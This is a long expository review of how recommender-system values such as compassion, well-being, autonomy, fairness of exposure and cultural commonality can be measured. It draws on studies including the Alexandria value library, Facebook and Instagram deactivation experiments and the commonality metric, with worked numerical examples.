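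The comparison with single annotators also favours the model. Suppose five people rate a post 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, which rounds to 1, so a model that answers 1 has no error. A person who answered 1 is compared with the unrounded average of the other four, 0.5, and so has an error of 0.5. This difference in scoring could explain at least part of the gap between 0.45 and 0.61.

Even so, the check shows that a cheap model can roughly stand in for a typical American rater who has been given the same definition, and the match is good for compassion. This matters because no platform could pay five people to read every post.

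Agreement between raters and the model does not establish construct validity, which is whether the definition captures the value it names. The library defines "Inspiration, awe" as "seeking guidance, motivation, and goals in uncertain times". Raters and the model might agree perfectly that a photograph of the Milky Way does not fit this definition, but most people would still call the photograph awe-inspiring.

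The library may cover less of the content of X than it seems to. Fewer than 3 per cent of the posts that the team labelled for merging received none of the 78 value labels, which the team takes as evidence of wide coverage. But labelling mistakes alone could produce a figure that low. If the model wrongly assigned each value to 5 per cent of posts, and the mistakes were independent, only 0.95⁷⁸, or about 2 per cent, of posts would get no label, even if none of them expressed any value.

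### What users did with a longer list

In an experiment, 257 people in the US re-ranked their own X feeds for ten minutes. A random 44 of them had the full library of 78 values, and the others had values from only one source. People with the full library put less weight on many individual values. The average weight on equality, for instance, was 0.07 among people with the full library and 0.50 among those with a single source.

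Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more values to choose from picked more precise ones, such as broad-mindedness or compassion. Another possibility is that fewer people considered each value when there were 78 to look through. Better evidence for the long list comes from 84 answers in which people given a single list named something it lacked. The full library had a counterpart for 55 of these, but it still lacked others, including wealth and queerness.

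People may also have used the values as topic filters. Of the 44 people with the full library, 17 asked for more of "A world at peace" and 18 asked for less. The 18 were much more likely to be tired of reading about war than opposed to peace. The team warns that such a library could drift from values towards topics. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn a population's values from its settings.

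### Readers see different values in the same post

An average of five ratings can hide a lot of disagreement. If the ratings are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, the average is 1, and a model that answers 1 gets a perfect score even though four of the five people gave a different rating.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined how much readers disagree about the values a post expresses. After completing a short training exercise and passing a test, 1,079 people in the US each rated 30 posts from a pool of 5,211 drawn from real X feeds. They rated how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, on a scale from 0 to 6.

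One post in the study read "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it saw a strong concern for equality and justice, and nobody saw tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a stranger's appearance. Another post was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader saw gratitude in it, and another saw a story about the player's success.

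The researchers measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the 19 values in the same order for a post and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| What they compared with one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| One other reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that readers agreed about | 0.294 |
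| The trained model, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

The correlation between two readers is low, at 0.201, but it understates how much they agree. If each reader sees one value in a post and the two values differ, the correlation is slightly below zero, even though both agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any values, the correlation is undefined, and Epstein and colleagues leave the pair out. They therefore treat the figures as useful for comparing methods rather than as an absolute level of agreement.

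Untrained GPT-4o agreed with readers less than they agreed with each other, whereas the model in Alexandria did better than a single annotator. These results are compatible because the tests were different. Alexandria tested how close a model came to an average, for one value at a time, while the GPT-4o study tested whether the model put 19 values in the same order as a particular person. Both models date from 2024. Current ones would probably apply a definition more reliably, but readers would still disagree about humility.

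Raters disagreed more about some values than others. On the scale from 0 to 6, individuals differed from the average of the other raters by 1.62 points for both humility and caring, but by only 0.41 for personal security. The figure for personal security is low partly because the value was rare, so most people rated most posts at or near zero. The results for protecting nature are stronger evidence that raters can detect a value. Posts that the researchers had selected for that value got an average rating of 3.08, other posts got 0.47, and individuals differed from the average by 0.74. Environmental sustainability, its closest counterpart in the catalogue, is probably among the easier entries to detect.

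Some of the disagreement between readers is predictable, so it can't all be random error from carelessness. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. When the researchers adjusted the model to each reader, using that person's answers to 25 questions about example posts, the model's agreement with readers rose from 0.294 to 0.334.

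A personalized classifier suits a tool like Alexandria, where users choose values for their own feeds. It is less useful to a regulator or a company that wants to report how much compassion a platform promotes, because the answer depends on whose judgements are used. The finding also casts doubt on Alexandria's third filter, which Kolluri and colleagues used to remove values that depend heavily on personal taste. Judgements about caring and humility, which they kept, also depend a good deal on the reader.

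### Which entries pass

The catalogue's entries differ in what somebody would have to examine to find out whether a recommender serves them.

| What to examine | Examples from the catalogue | Can one post be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What the post expresses | Compassion, tolerance, tradition, environmental sustainability | Yes, as far as readers agree |
| Whether the post is true | Accuracy | Only with outside information |
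| The other posts in the feed | Diversity | No |
| How the platform works | Control, transparency, accountability | No |
| What happens to the user | Mental health, personal growth | No, although a post can be about them |

A model can recognise compassion in a single post about as well as a typical rater can, and a platform could start promoting compassionate posts without redesigning anything else. However, readers will disagree about whether many posts are compassionate, and seeing more of them may not make people kinder.

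Only some threats to safety can be detected in a single post. Classifiers can recognise a threat or a slur in one post, and the library includes a value for abusive content from the Reddit study. But if 500 strangers each sent a woman one mildly sarcastic reply on the same afternoon, no single reply would look like harassment.

Control, transparency and diversity can't be detected in a single post, even with better language models, because the post doesn't contain the necessary information. Giving users control requires settings that work and that people can find. Transparency requires the platform to explain its ranking, and diversity requires it to compare posts with one another. A team that starts with what a classifier can detect will therefore tend to leave these three values until last.

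## Why well-being, autonomy and fairness are hard to measure

Well-being, autonomy and fairness are hard to measure even with full access to a platform. Well-being changes slowly and depends mostly on things outside the app. People disagree about what autonomy is, and may not notice when they lose it. Fairness has exact formulas, but both users and creators are entitled to fair treatment, and satisfying one formula can mean violating another.

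In *Project HERMES*, a study by the Slovak research institute KInIT, people who build, run or are affected by recommenders ranked 31 values adapted from the catalogue. Developers tended to favour values they could define in measurable terms, such as accuracy and explainability, and often struggled with wider social concerns.

### Three questionnaires about well-being

For well-being, Stray and colleagues suggest three questionnaires from psychology.

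| Questionnaire | What it measures | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | How people judge their lives overall | "The conditions of my life are excellent" |
| Positive Affect and Negative Affect Scales | Recent good and bad feelings | How far someone has felt interested, distressed, excited or upset over the past week |
| Scale of Psychological Wellbeing | How well people function | Autonomy, self-acceptance, purpose in life, positive relationships |

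A person can score well on one measure of well-being and badly on another. A man caring for his dying mother may feel distressed all week but have a strong sense of purpose. A student who spends the term watching comedy clips may feel cheerful but think her life is going nowhere. According to the catalogue, platforms should provide both pleasure and lasting satisfaction, so a team that uses a single questionnaire leaves part of the entry unmeasured.

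A bigger difficulty is that a feed is a small part of most people's lives. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a large survey of American users of the two platforms in 2020. Republicans scored 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) higher than Democrats on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, after adjusting for other characteristics. People who earned $50,000 to $100,000 scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than people who earned less. The paper found much smaller effects when people left either platform.

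### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Comparing heavy and light users can't show whether a platform makes people unhappy, because unhappy people may spend more time online. Economists have therefore paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) reports an experiment that did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections.

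Researchers recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and asked how much money they would want for giving it up. They then randomly assigned those who would accept less than $102 either to deactivate their accounts (580 people) or to a control group (1,081 people), according to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of tools for limiting Facebook use.

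Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Participants also answered short daily questions by text message. Those answers suggested an improvement too, but the effect was not statistically significant, so the conclusion depends partly on how people are asked.

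The catalogue's example designs for well-being include encouraging active rather than passive use of social media. But Allcott and colleagues found little evidence that Facebook was better for people who comment and post than for those who mostly scroll.

Academics and Meta ran the larger study together before the 2020 presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The researchers offered 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Everybody deactivated an account, which made it less likely that people would report feeling better just because they had been asked to leave.

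Allcott and colleagues asked people how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, with five possible answers from "never" to "all of the time". The table compares the results with those of the earlier study. The percentiles are based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
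| Participants | 1,661 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Extra time away | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Improvement, in standard deviations | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where someone at the 50th percentile would end up | 53.6th | 52.4th | 51.6th |

These effects are small. Averaged across both platforms and all three questions, the 2020 result is equivalent to about four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In a review of 419 trials, the typical psychological intervention improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Facebook was about 22 per cent as large, and that of leaving Instagram about 15 per cent, although the working paper swaps these two percentages.

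The Instagram result is also less certain. It is statistically significant on its own but not after the planned adjustment for the many other outcomes in the study. Among women aged 18 to 24, the improvement was 0.111, which fits public worries about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, so the results may not hold for users in general.

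### Why these experiments don't isolate the ranking

Deactivating a Facebook account removes the ranking algorithm along with friends' posts, groups, adverts, notifications and the temptation to check for replies. Suppose Facebook lowers well-being by 0.06 standard deviations overall. The ranking might lower it by 0.10 while contact with friends raises it by 0.04, or the ranking might have no effect and notifications might cause the whole drop. Both explanations fit the result, but an engineer would have a reason to change the ranking only if the first were true.

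People who leave one platform also shift much of that time to other apps. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for some participants and found that leaving Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only nine. People who left Instagram cut their use of it by 20 minutes a day and spent all of that time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The experiment is therefore partly a comparison of one company's recommender with another's.

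A platform can also affect well-being without a ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues cite research showing that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed.

The small effects don't prove that social media does little harm either. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that these trials test what happens when one person quits for a few weeks, often after years of use. Critics mainly worry about a whole generation joining. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so after she logs off. If all her classmates are still online, she may also miss invitations and hear about the same posts at school. Felton suggests randomizing whole groups, since changing one person's use usually leaves their social surroundings unchanged.

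A better way to test the ranking is to change people's feeds while they stay on the platform. Stray and colleagues did this for six months in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The alternative algorithms slightly reduced political hostility, but the researchers found no effect on well-being. Participants reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from two algorithms, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

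That result is some evidence that a new ranking won't greatly improve well-being, but it is far from conclusive. The researchers chose the algorithms mainly to reduce polarization, and there was little reason to expect more election news to soothe people. The browser extension also worked only on desktop computers, while people use social media mostly on their phones.

Critics who say that well-being can't be operationalized are largely right if they mean that a platform can't score each post for its effect on a person's life. But a platform can still use well-being to evaluate a whole ranking system. It could give two random groups different rankings for six months and then ask both groups the three questions from the 2020 study. The number of people it would need follows from a standard rule of thumb, for the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting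 a real effect:

people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.06, the size of the effect of leaving Facebook, would require about 4,400 people in each group. If the new ranking had a third of that effect, the platform would need 40,000 per group. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce both numbers. Few universities can recruit 80,000 people, but a large platform could do it with a tiny share of its users. Engineers would still need a faster signal, such as predicted survey answers, for everyday decisions, and could use the long trial to check whether that signal was misleading. To address Felton's concern, the platform could also change the ranking for whole schools or towns.

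### What counts as autonomy

Well-being has established questionnaires that suit an experiment, but researchers who want to measure autonomy first have to agree on what it is. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, notes that virtually all theories of autonomy require both liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity for intentional action). The catalogue cites this short position paper under both liberty and agency.

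Varshney argues that recommenders take away people's liberty by controlling what they do, and often their agency too, because users must accept the system or go without the service. This is too sweeping. A librarian who suggests a novel influences what somebody reads, but few people would call that a loss of liberty. The disagreement is over when influence becomes control. Possible tests include whether the person knows about the influence, whether they can easily resist it, and whether it serves their aims or somebody else's. A video app that automatically plays the next episode passes the first test, since viewers can see it happening, but may fail the second when they are tired late at night.

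Varshney proposes measuring autonomy with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire that psychologists developed from self-determination theory. The theory treats autonomy as one of three basic human needs, alongside competence and good relationships. The questionnaire covers whether people act in line with their own values, whether they take an interest in their own experience, and how easily others can control them. It was designed to measure individual character, but Varshney proposes averaging many users' scores to measure how well a system respects autonomy. Researchers have already used the index in this way to assess technology for older people.

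The proposal is more promising than the Autonomy Scale in Stray and colleagues' catalogue, which includes autonomy in relation to family loyalty as a component. But a platform would still need a randomized comparison, because independent-minded people may choose different apps. The index also measures a fairly stable trait, so scores would probably change slowly after a new feed is introduced. And people can report only the influences they notice. In the earlier example, a runner who is happy with the wish to run a marathon might score very high even though the fitness app planted that wish.

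Varshney leaves open whether a mathematical definition could replace tests with people. Such a definition would be convenient for engineers, but someone would still have to decide which influences count as controlling.

### Feeling in control and having control

Control over the recommender looks easier to measure, because a platform can count its settings and ask people about them. The catalogue suggests the survey statement "I feel in control of my news feed", which Stray and colleagues take from a 2018 study by Vaccaro and others. But the answers can mislead. In that study, placebo controls with random effects still made people more satisfied with the system, so a company could raise its satisfaction scores by adding a control that does nothing.

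The opposite mistake also happens. In an experiment by Loecherbach, users had real control over how diverse their feeds were, but the diversity they perceived did not correlate with the actual diversity.

Counting how often people use the controls doesn't solve the problem. Stray and colleagues report that most users never use them. Many don't know the controls exist or what they do, while others find them hard to use or not worth the trouble. A low count could mean that people are happy with their feeds, that they have given up, or that the menu is hard to find.

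Even a simple instruction can be ambiguous. If someone asks for less football, it is unclear whether the system should also hide a story about a player's political protest, whether it should halve the number of football posts or remove nearly all of them, and how long the change should last. Stray and colleagues mention a design that shows people which items a setting would add or remove before they confirm it. Another approach is to give a familiar button a second purpose. Facebook's "Care" reaction, for example, sends a message to a friend and also gives the ranking system some feedback.

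A platform could measure whether a setting gives people real control by comparing their feeds before and after it acts on their requests. Suppose 1,000 people ask for less football, which makes up 20 per cent of their feeds. The platform acts on half of the requests at once and on the other half a week later. If football falls to 5 per cent for the first group and is 19 per cent for the group still waiting, the setting caused a drop of 14 percentage points. The platform could then ask people whether this was the change they wanted. If the setting did nothing, the two groups' feeds would have similar amounts of football. If it were buried in a menu, few people would make requests.

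### Influence, self-control and manipulation

A recommender with working controls can still manipulate people. Stray and colleagues describe manipulation as unwanted changes in attitude or behaviour, even if nobody intended them. To measure manipulation by this definition, researchers have to show that the recommender changed someone's attitude or behaviour and that the change was unwanted.

Much of the early evidence that recommenders change people came from simulations. In these models, users choose certain items, the recommender narrows what it offers in response, and the users' preferences shift in that direction. Several teams got this result with different assumptions, which makes the mechanism plausible, but simulated users change only in the ways their programmers allow. Tests with automated accounts show what a platform recommends to someone who keeps watching the same kind of video,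 but they can't show whether the recommendations change people's opinions, because the accounts have none.

Experiments with people can provide stronger evidence. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned active X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their political opinions, while those who switched away from it showed no comparable change. Part of the reason is that people exposed to the algorithm started following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed.

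This is good evidence that a ranking algorithm can change what people think and whom they choose to follow. Whether the change was manipulation depends on whether people wanted it, and their answer may depend on when researchers ask. Before the change, a person may reject something they would later be glad of, such as a taste for opera. Afterwards, they judge the change by their new preferences. Researchers could ask at both times, but if the answers differ, deciding which should count requires a theory of autonomy.

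Failures of self-control are easier to detect, because people often complain about them as they happen. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) compared two groups of users. The first group said that Facebook had a negative impact on their lives and that they lacked control over their use, and the second did not. The first group received 27.4 per cent more notifications and responded to a larger share of them. The differences were small in statistical terms, and the comparison can't show whether notifications cause the problem or come with heavier use.

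Several weeks after the 2018 deactivation experiment ended, the people who had left Facebook were using its mobile app 22 per cent less than the controls. Deactivation also lowered the payment people wanted for giving up Facebook for another four weeks, by up to 14 per cent. Allcott and colleagues think that Facebook may be habit-forming, or that people had underestimated how much they would enjoy life without it. Either way, their earlier use was a poor guide to what they would choose with more experience. But most people still wanted a substantial payment to stay away, so it would be wrong to treat all their use as compulsion.

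These findings suggest an answer to the objection that autonomy is too contested to measure. People who disagree about what autonomy is can still agree on some clear failures, such as a system that ignores an instruction it has offered to follow, or one that keeps people scrolling for far longer than they intended. An app could ask a sample of users each morning how long they plan to spend on it, then compare their answers with what they do. If people plan on 30 minutes and spend 70, and turning off automatic play cuts this to 45, then automatic play accounts for 25 of the 40 unplanned minutes. Some unplanned time is welcome, such as a long conversation with an old friend, so the app should also ask whether people regret it. This measure would miss the fitness app, but it would detect many practices that hardly anyone would defend.

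### Similar quality, unequal exposure

Fairness has the opposite problem from autonomy, because researchers have produced many formulas for it. The catalogue's example indicator is simply "fairness metrics in classification and recommendation". One way to sort the metrics is by who is claiming fair treatment. Consumer fairness concerns how well the system serves different users, and provider fairness concerns how it distributes attention among the people who supply the content. Some systems have to consider both. A home rental site, for instance, should treat minority tenants and minority landlords fairly.

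Provider fairness is difficult partly because of position bias, the tendency of people to pay more attention to items near the top of a list. A common assumption is that exposure falls with rank as follows:

exposure weight = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + rank)

Suppose an education app has four physics lessons of almost equal quality, two by men and two by women. The app ranks them by relevance, which here means how useful it expects each lesson to be. All the numbers are invented.

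| Rank | Teacher | Relevance | Exposure weight | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.000 | 39.0% |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.631 | 24.6% |
| 3 | Woman | 0.80 | 0.500 | 19.5% |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.431 | 16.8% |

The men's lessons have 50.6 per cent of the total relevance but get 64 per cent of the exposure. The top lesson is only 4 per cent more relevant than the bottom one, yet it gets 2.3 times as much exposure. Ranking the lessons is enough to turn a small difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure, even if nobody is prejudiced.

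The relevance scores may be part of the problem too. Lessons that used to be near the top will have collected more clicks, so if the app estimates relevance from past clicks, the women's slightly lower scores could be a result of their earlier positions.

No fixed order gives the two groups equal exposure. The closest split is 56 to 44, with one group in positions 1 and 4 and the other in positions 2 and 3. The app can give each group exactly 50 per cent by putting the men first for half of its users and the women first for the other half. Stray and colleagues describe algorithms based on this idea, which match attention to value on average across many lists.

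The correction barely reduces ranking quality for most users. A standard quality score multiplies each item's relevance by its exposure weight and adds up the results. The original order scores 2.071 and the reversed one 2.057, so the score falls by less than 1 per cent even for the users who see the women first.

### When fairness to creators is unfair to users

The loss of relevance can be much greater for some users than for others. Suppose one in ten of the app's learners is deaf, and only the men's lessons have captions. For deaf learners, each captioned lesson has a relevance of 0.9 and each of the others 0.1. The table shows what happens if the app varies the order for everyone.

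| | Men's lessons always first | Order varies |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of exposure | 36% | 50% |
| Average score for hearing learners | 2.071 | 2.064 |
| Average score for deaf learners | 1.561 | 1.281 |

The female teachers now get equal exposure, but deaf learners' average score falls by 18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for hearing learners. An average across all users would largely hide this, because the change barely affects nine out of ten of them.

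The app could always show deaf learners the captioned lessons first. The women would still get half of the total exposure if their lessons came first for 56 per cent of hearing learners instead of 50 per cent. But the app would need to know who is deaf, which many people would rather not tell it. And if more than half of all learners needed captions, equal exposure would be impossible without showing some of them uncaptioned lessons first.

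Creators compete for attention, so one teacher can move up the list only if another moves down. But Stray and colleagues point out that improving recommendations for one group of users need not make them worse for another. If the app paid for captions on the women's lessons, deaf learners would gain and no other user would be worse off. A metric that only compares the two groups of users might not lead the app to add captions, because the app could also improve its score by giving hearing learners worse recommendations.

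The best argument that fairness can be operationalized is that its formulas conflict only because each is precise enough to calculate. Someone still has to decide who has a claim, what they are sharing, and what division would be fair. The education app could commit to giving male and female teachers exposure in proportion to relevance over each month, with no group of users losing more than 1 per cent. People could reasonably object that the women deserve more, or that 1 per cent is too strict, but they would know what they were arguing about, and an auditor could check whether the app had met its commitment.

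The auditor would also have to check the assumptions behind the figures. With the position weights from the earlier example of news diversity, the men's original share of exposure would be 72 per cent instead of 64. A platform that records which items people see doesn't have to guess these weights. Having somebody write the calculation from scratch could also help catch errors in existing code. When KInIT examined five publications on recommenders that balance several objectives, it found that researchers had reused one another's code and passed on its errors, so the agreement between their results was not independent confirmation.

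## What critics found missing

Critics of recommenders have named several values that the 2022 catalogue lacks, such as shared culture and artistic quality. They have also raised concerns that the catalogue mentions but hardly develops, and some doubt that any list of values for an algorithm can be enough. These critics were writing about commercial recommenders, or about attempts to fix them with better algorithms, and were not reviewing the catalogue, so how far each objection applies to it depends on what its entries contain.

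### Principles from public service media

The most developed critique comes from a group that includes Georgina Born, an anthropologist of music who has studied the BBC for more than two decades, and the computer scientists Fernando Diaz and Andres Ferraro. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a month after the catalogue's preprint, argues that recommenders for films, music and books should follow the principles of public service media. These are publicly funded broadcasters, such as the BBC and its Canadian and Australian counterparts, that are independent of government and must serve the whole population. Neither this paper nor its longer version, *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), cites the catalogue. Diaz worked at Google at the time, so the critique came partly from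 within the industry.

The table sets six of the principles beside the catalogue's closest entries.

| Principle | What it asks of a service for music, films or books | Closest entry in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Treat people as members of a society as well as consumers | Civic Engagement, which is about voting and community work |
| Universality | Reach everyone, cover every genre, and give the whole population some experiences in common | Accessibility, Inclusiveness, for the first part only |
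| Quality | Meet high standards of craft, imagination and integrity, judged within each genre | None |
| Innovation | Offer works that take a genre somewhere new | None |
| Diversity | Offer a range of genres and of artists from different backgrounds | Diversity |
| Accountability | Answer to the public | Accountability |

Born's group ties these principles to cultural citizenship, the idea that belonging to a society includes seeing your own culture represented in it and knowing something about other people's cultures. Ferraro and colleagues cite the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience. By this standard, a music service could serve every minority's taste perfectly and still fail if nobody outside each group heard that group's music.

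Two of the people who compiled the catalogue worked at the BBC, a public service broadcaster, and the journal version suggests that designers could learn from the tradition of public-service journalism. But Stray and colleagues suggest this for news, as a way of getting the right information to the right people, and do not apply it to songs or films.

### Does personalization dissolve shared culture?

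The group mainly objects to personalization itself. They borrow from political theory the idea of a public, a set of people who have seen or heard the same things and know that others have too. Everyone who watches a football final belongs to one. A streaming service that makes a separate playlist for each customer can have a hundred million listeners who don't form a public, because they haven't heard the same things.

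The catalogue has no entry for common ground between people with different interests. "Community, Belonging" is about members of a group caring for one another, and the example design for "Connection" is to recommend people and groups with similar interests. That design may help a lonely birdwatcher, but it doesn't help birdwatchers find something to talk about with heavy metal fans.

It is uncertain whether personalization leaves people with less in common. In the evidence on news that Stray and colleagues review, personalized services showed different users quite similar stories, and a few sources supplied much of what appeared in Google News and Apple News. Born's group also complains that recommenders for culture favour popular, English-language works from major producers. If they do, people still have many popular works in common.

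The two complaints are compatible if each listener gets the same few hits plus a private niche. In that case, the objection should be narrower. People still share some culture, but recommenders let popularity decide what they share, and the works that lose out are the ones public broadcasters would have made a point of showing to everybody.

### How the commonality metric works

The group turned its objection into a metric called commonality, which measures how familiar a whole population becomes with certain kinds of cultural content. Editors first choose the categories they want to promote, such as West African films or films by women. The metric then estimates the probability that every user becomes familiar with a category.

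The first step is to calculate each user's familiarity. Ferraro and colleagues assume that people read a list of recommendations from the top and may stop after any item.

familiarity = sum, over all positions, of (probability of stopping there × share of the category seen by then)

Suppose a service has only two West African films and places them first and third on a user's list. After each film on the list, there is a 50 per cent chance that she stops reading. She stops after the first film with probability 0.5 and after the second with probability 0.25, and in both cases she has seen half of the category. She reaches the third film with probability 0.25 and has then seen all of it. Her familiarity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

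The second step is to multiply everyone's familiarity together:

commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of the last user

Most metrics for recommenders take an average instead. The table shows the difference for two invented services with three users each.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
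| Service B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Service A has the higher average because two enthusiasts make up for a third person who sees almost nothing. Commonality is a product, so one very low figure reduces it sharply, and Service B's is more than twice as high. The product is the more faithful measure for a broadcaster with a duty to reach everyone.

The measure multiplies users' familiarity scores, so a single score of zero makes the result zero for the whole population. This could happen if one user opened the app by mistake and closed it again. Ferraro and colleagues call their approach "very conservative" but argue that it discourages services from systematically neglecting a category.

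Multiplying also produces extremely small numbers. The group tested the metric on a public dataset of 6,040 users from the film site MovieLens. If every user had a familiarity of 0.9, commonality would be about 10⁻²⁷⁶, close to the smallest number that ordinary software can store. Averaging these scores across categories is risky because one category's score can be many orders of magnitude larger than the rest and determine the average alone. In 2023 the group therefore switched to logarithms and combined categories by adding up each algorithm's ranks across them.

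The metric also doesn't require people to see the same works. If a category has ten films, and one user sees the first five while another sees the other five, each has a familiarity of 0.5 and the product is 0.25. The product is the same if both see the first five, although only then could they discuss a film they had both watched. Commonality therefore measures whether everyone gets to know a kind of film, which suits Hall's argument well, but not whether they all watched the same thing, as with the football final.

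The metric also doesn't account for differences in what people already know. A woman who grew up with Nigerian cinema counts as a beginner, so the service still has to show her that category. The group accepts this for the sake of a shared experience, but notes that it might bore people with niche interests.

### What the experiments found

Ferraro and colleagues compared about 20 recommendation algorithms on the MovieLens data. They picked categories that recommenders tend to neglect, including films by women, independent films and films from various non-Western regions. The algorithm that best predicted people's ratings had very low commonality. Putting films in random order gave the worst predictions but much higher commonality. The group concluded that a company that chooses among existing algorithms by accuracy will tend to sacrifice commonality.

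The 2023 paper weakens that conclusion. It adds music from Last.fm and books from LibraryThing, and uses the new method of combining categories. The table gives the rank correlations of commonality with NDCG, a standard accuracy score that rewards a system for putting items a person likes near the top of the list, and with a version of intra-list distance, the usual measure of variety within a list. A negative figure means that the two measures tend to rank the algorithms in opposite orders.

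| Data | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with intra-list distance |
|---|---|---|
| Films, 2022 paper | −0.45 | – |
| Films, 2023 paper | −0.21 | 0.73 |
| Music, 2023 paper | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Books, 2023 paper | 0.07 | 0.78 |

For films, the conflict between commonality and accuracy shrank by more than half. For books, the two were hardly related, and for music, the more accurate algorithms tended to have higher commonality. So personalization does not have to reduce shared culture, at least as measured by this metric.

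The last column also raises the question of whether anyone needs the new metric. A correlation of 0.73 to 0.85 means that commonality and intra-list distance agree on which of two algorithms is better about 87 to 93 per cent of the time. Ferraro and colleagues reply that this is still far from perfect agreement, and that intra-list distance captures average exposure while commonality captures simultaneous exposure. For choosing among existing algorithms, the older measure would do nearly as well. The case for commonality is stronger when a team designs something new, because it could reach a high average by serving enthusiasts, as Service A does.

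The group also tried a simple way of raising commonality. For each user, the system keeps the usual personalized list and makes a second one from the promoted categories, taking an item from each category in turn. It then fills each slot at random from one of the two lists, using a set probability. If the personalized list has an 80 per cent chance of filling each slot, a playlist of 20 songs will have about four from the promoted list. In tests on the film data, commonality rose and accuracy fell gradually as the share of promoted items increased. Someone therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more commonality.

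Someone also has to choose the categories, and Ferraro and colleagues want editors to do it. These editors would answer to a "value community" of people who know a genre well and argue about what matters in it. Ferraro and colleagues distrust fixed labels for genres and identities, which become outdated and can turn people into types. But no such editors took part in the experiments. The researchers chose the categories from the labels in the data, so nobody has yet tested the editors' role, which is supposed to make the proposal legitimate.

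### Sharing without knowing it

The group acknowledges that people in a public know they are sharing something, and that its metric misses this essential feature. The coin toss mixes promoted songs in with personalized ones, so a listener in Leeds may hear the same Malian guitarist as four million other people that week and assume the app picked the song just for her. Her familiarity with the category goes up, and so does commonality, but she has no more reason than before to mention the song to a colleague.

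No ranking formula can fix this, because listeners need to see the missing information on the screen. A service could list the shared songs separately, labelled as the songs everyone in the country is getting this week. It could then ask people whether they had talked about any of them with someone. That would be a better test of shared culture than commonality, though slower and harder to calculate.

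### Quality and tastes that develop

Commercial recommenders rate a song by how listeners respond to it. Born's group objects that this leaves out what the musician was trying to do and how well they did it. The catalogue has the same gap. Its entries cover whether content is true, safe, varied or inspiring, but not whether a work is good. The appendix defines "progress" by economic, social and cultural development rather than artistic innovation.

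A related objection is that recommenders treat taste as fixed, as if people already know what they like and want something similar next. The group prefers the literary scholar Hans-Robert Jauss's theory that audiences come to a work with expectations formed by other works of its kind. A good work meets some of these expectations and exceeds others, so the audience expects something slightly different next time. A recommender that gives a man who likes sea shanties only more sea shanties meets his expectations but never changes them.

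Broadcasters have sometimes used market research without letting it dictate what they played. In the late 1990s, for example, the BBC's pop station, Radio 1, adopted the motto "New Music First" and gave airtime to new bands and unfamiliar genres.

Some recommenders can follow changes in taste, so the claim that they treat it as fixed goes too far as a description of the technology. Stray and colleagues describe systems that model how a user's state changes from one item to the next. Others use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to plan a series of recommendations. In one educational system, such planning led students to learn faster and complete more courses than a fixed sequence did. But the journal version notes that most recommenders in use predict only the immediate response, and that companies have mainly used the longer-term methods to increase engagement.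 The systems that follow changes in taste still can't identify which changes would be good for the listener.

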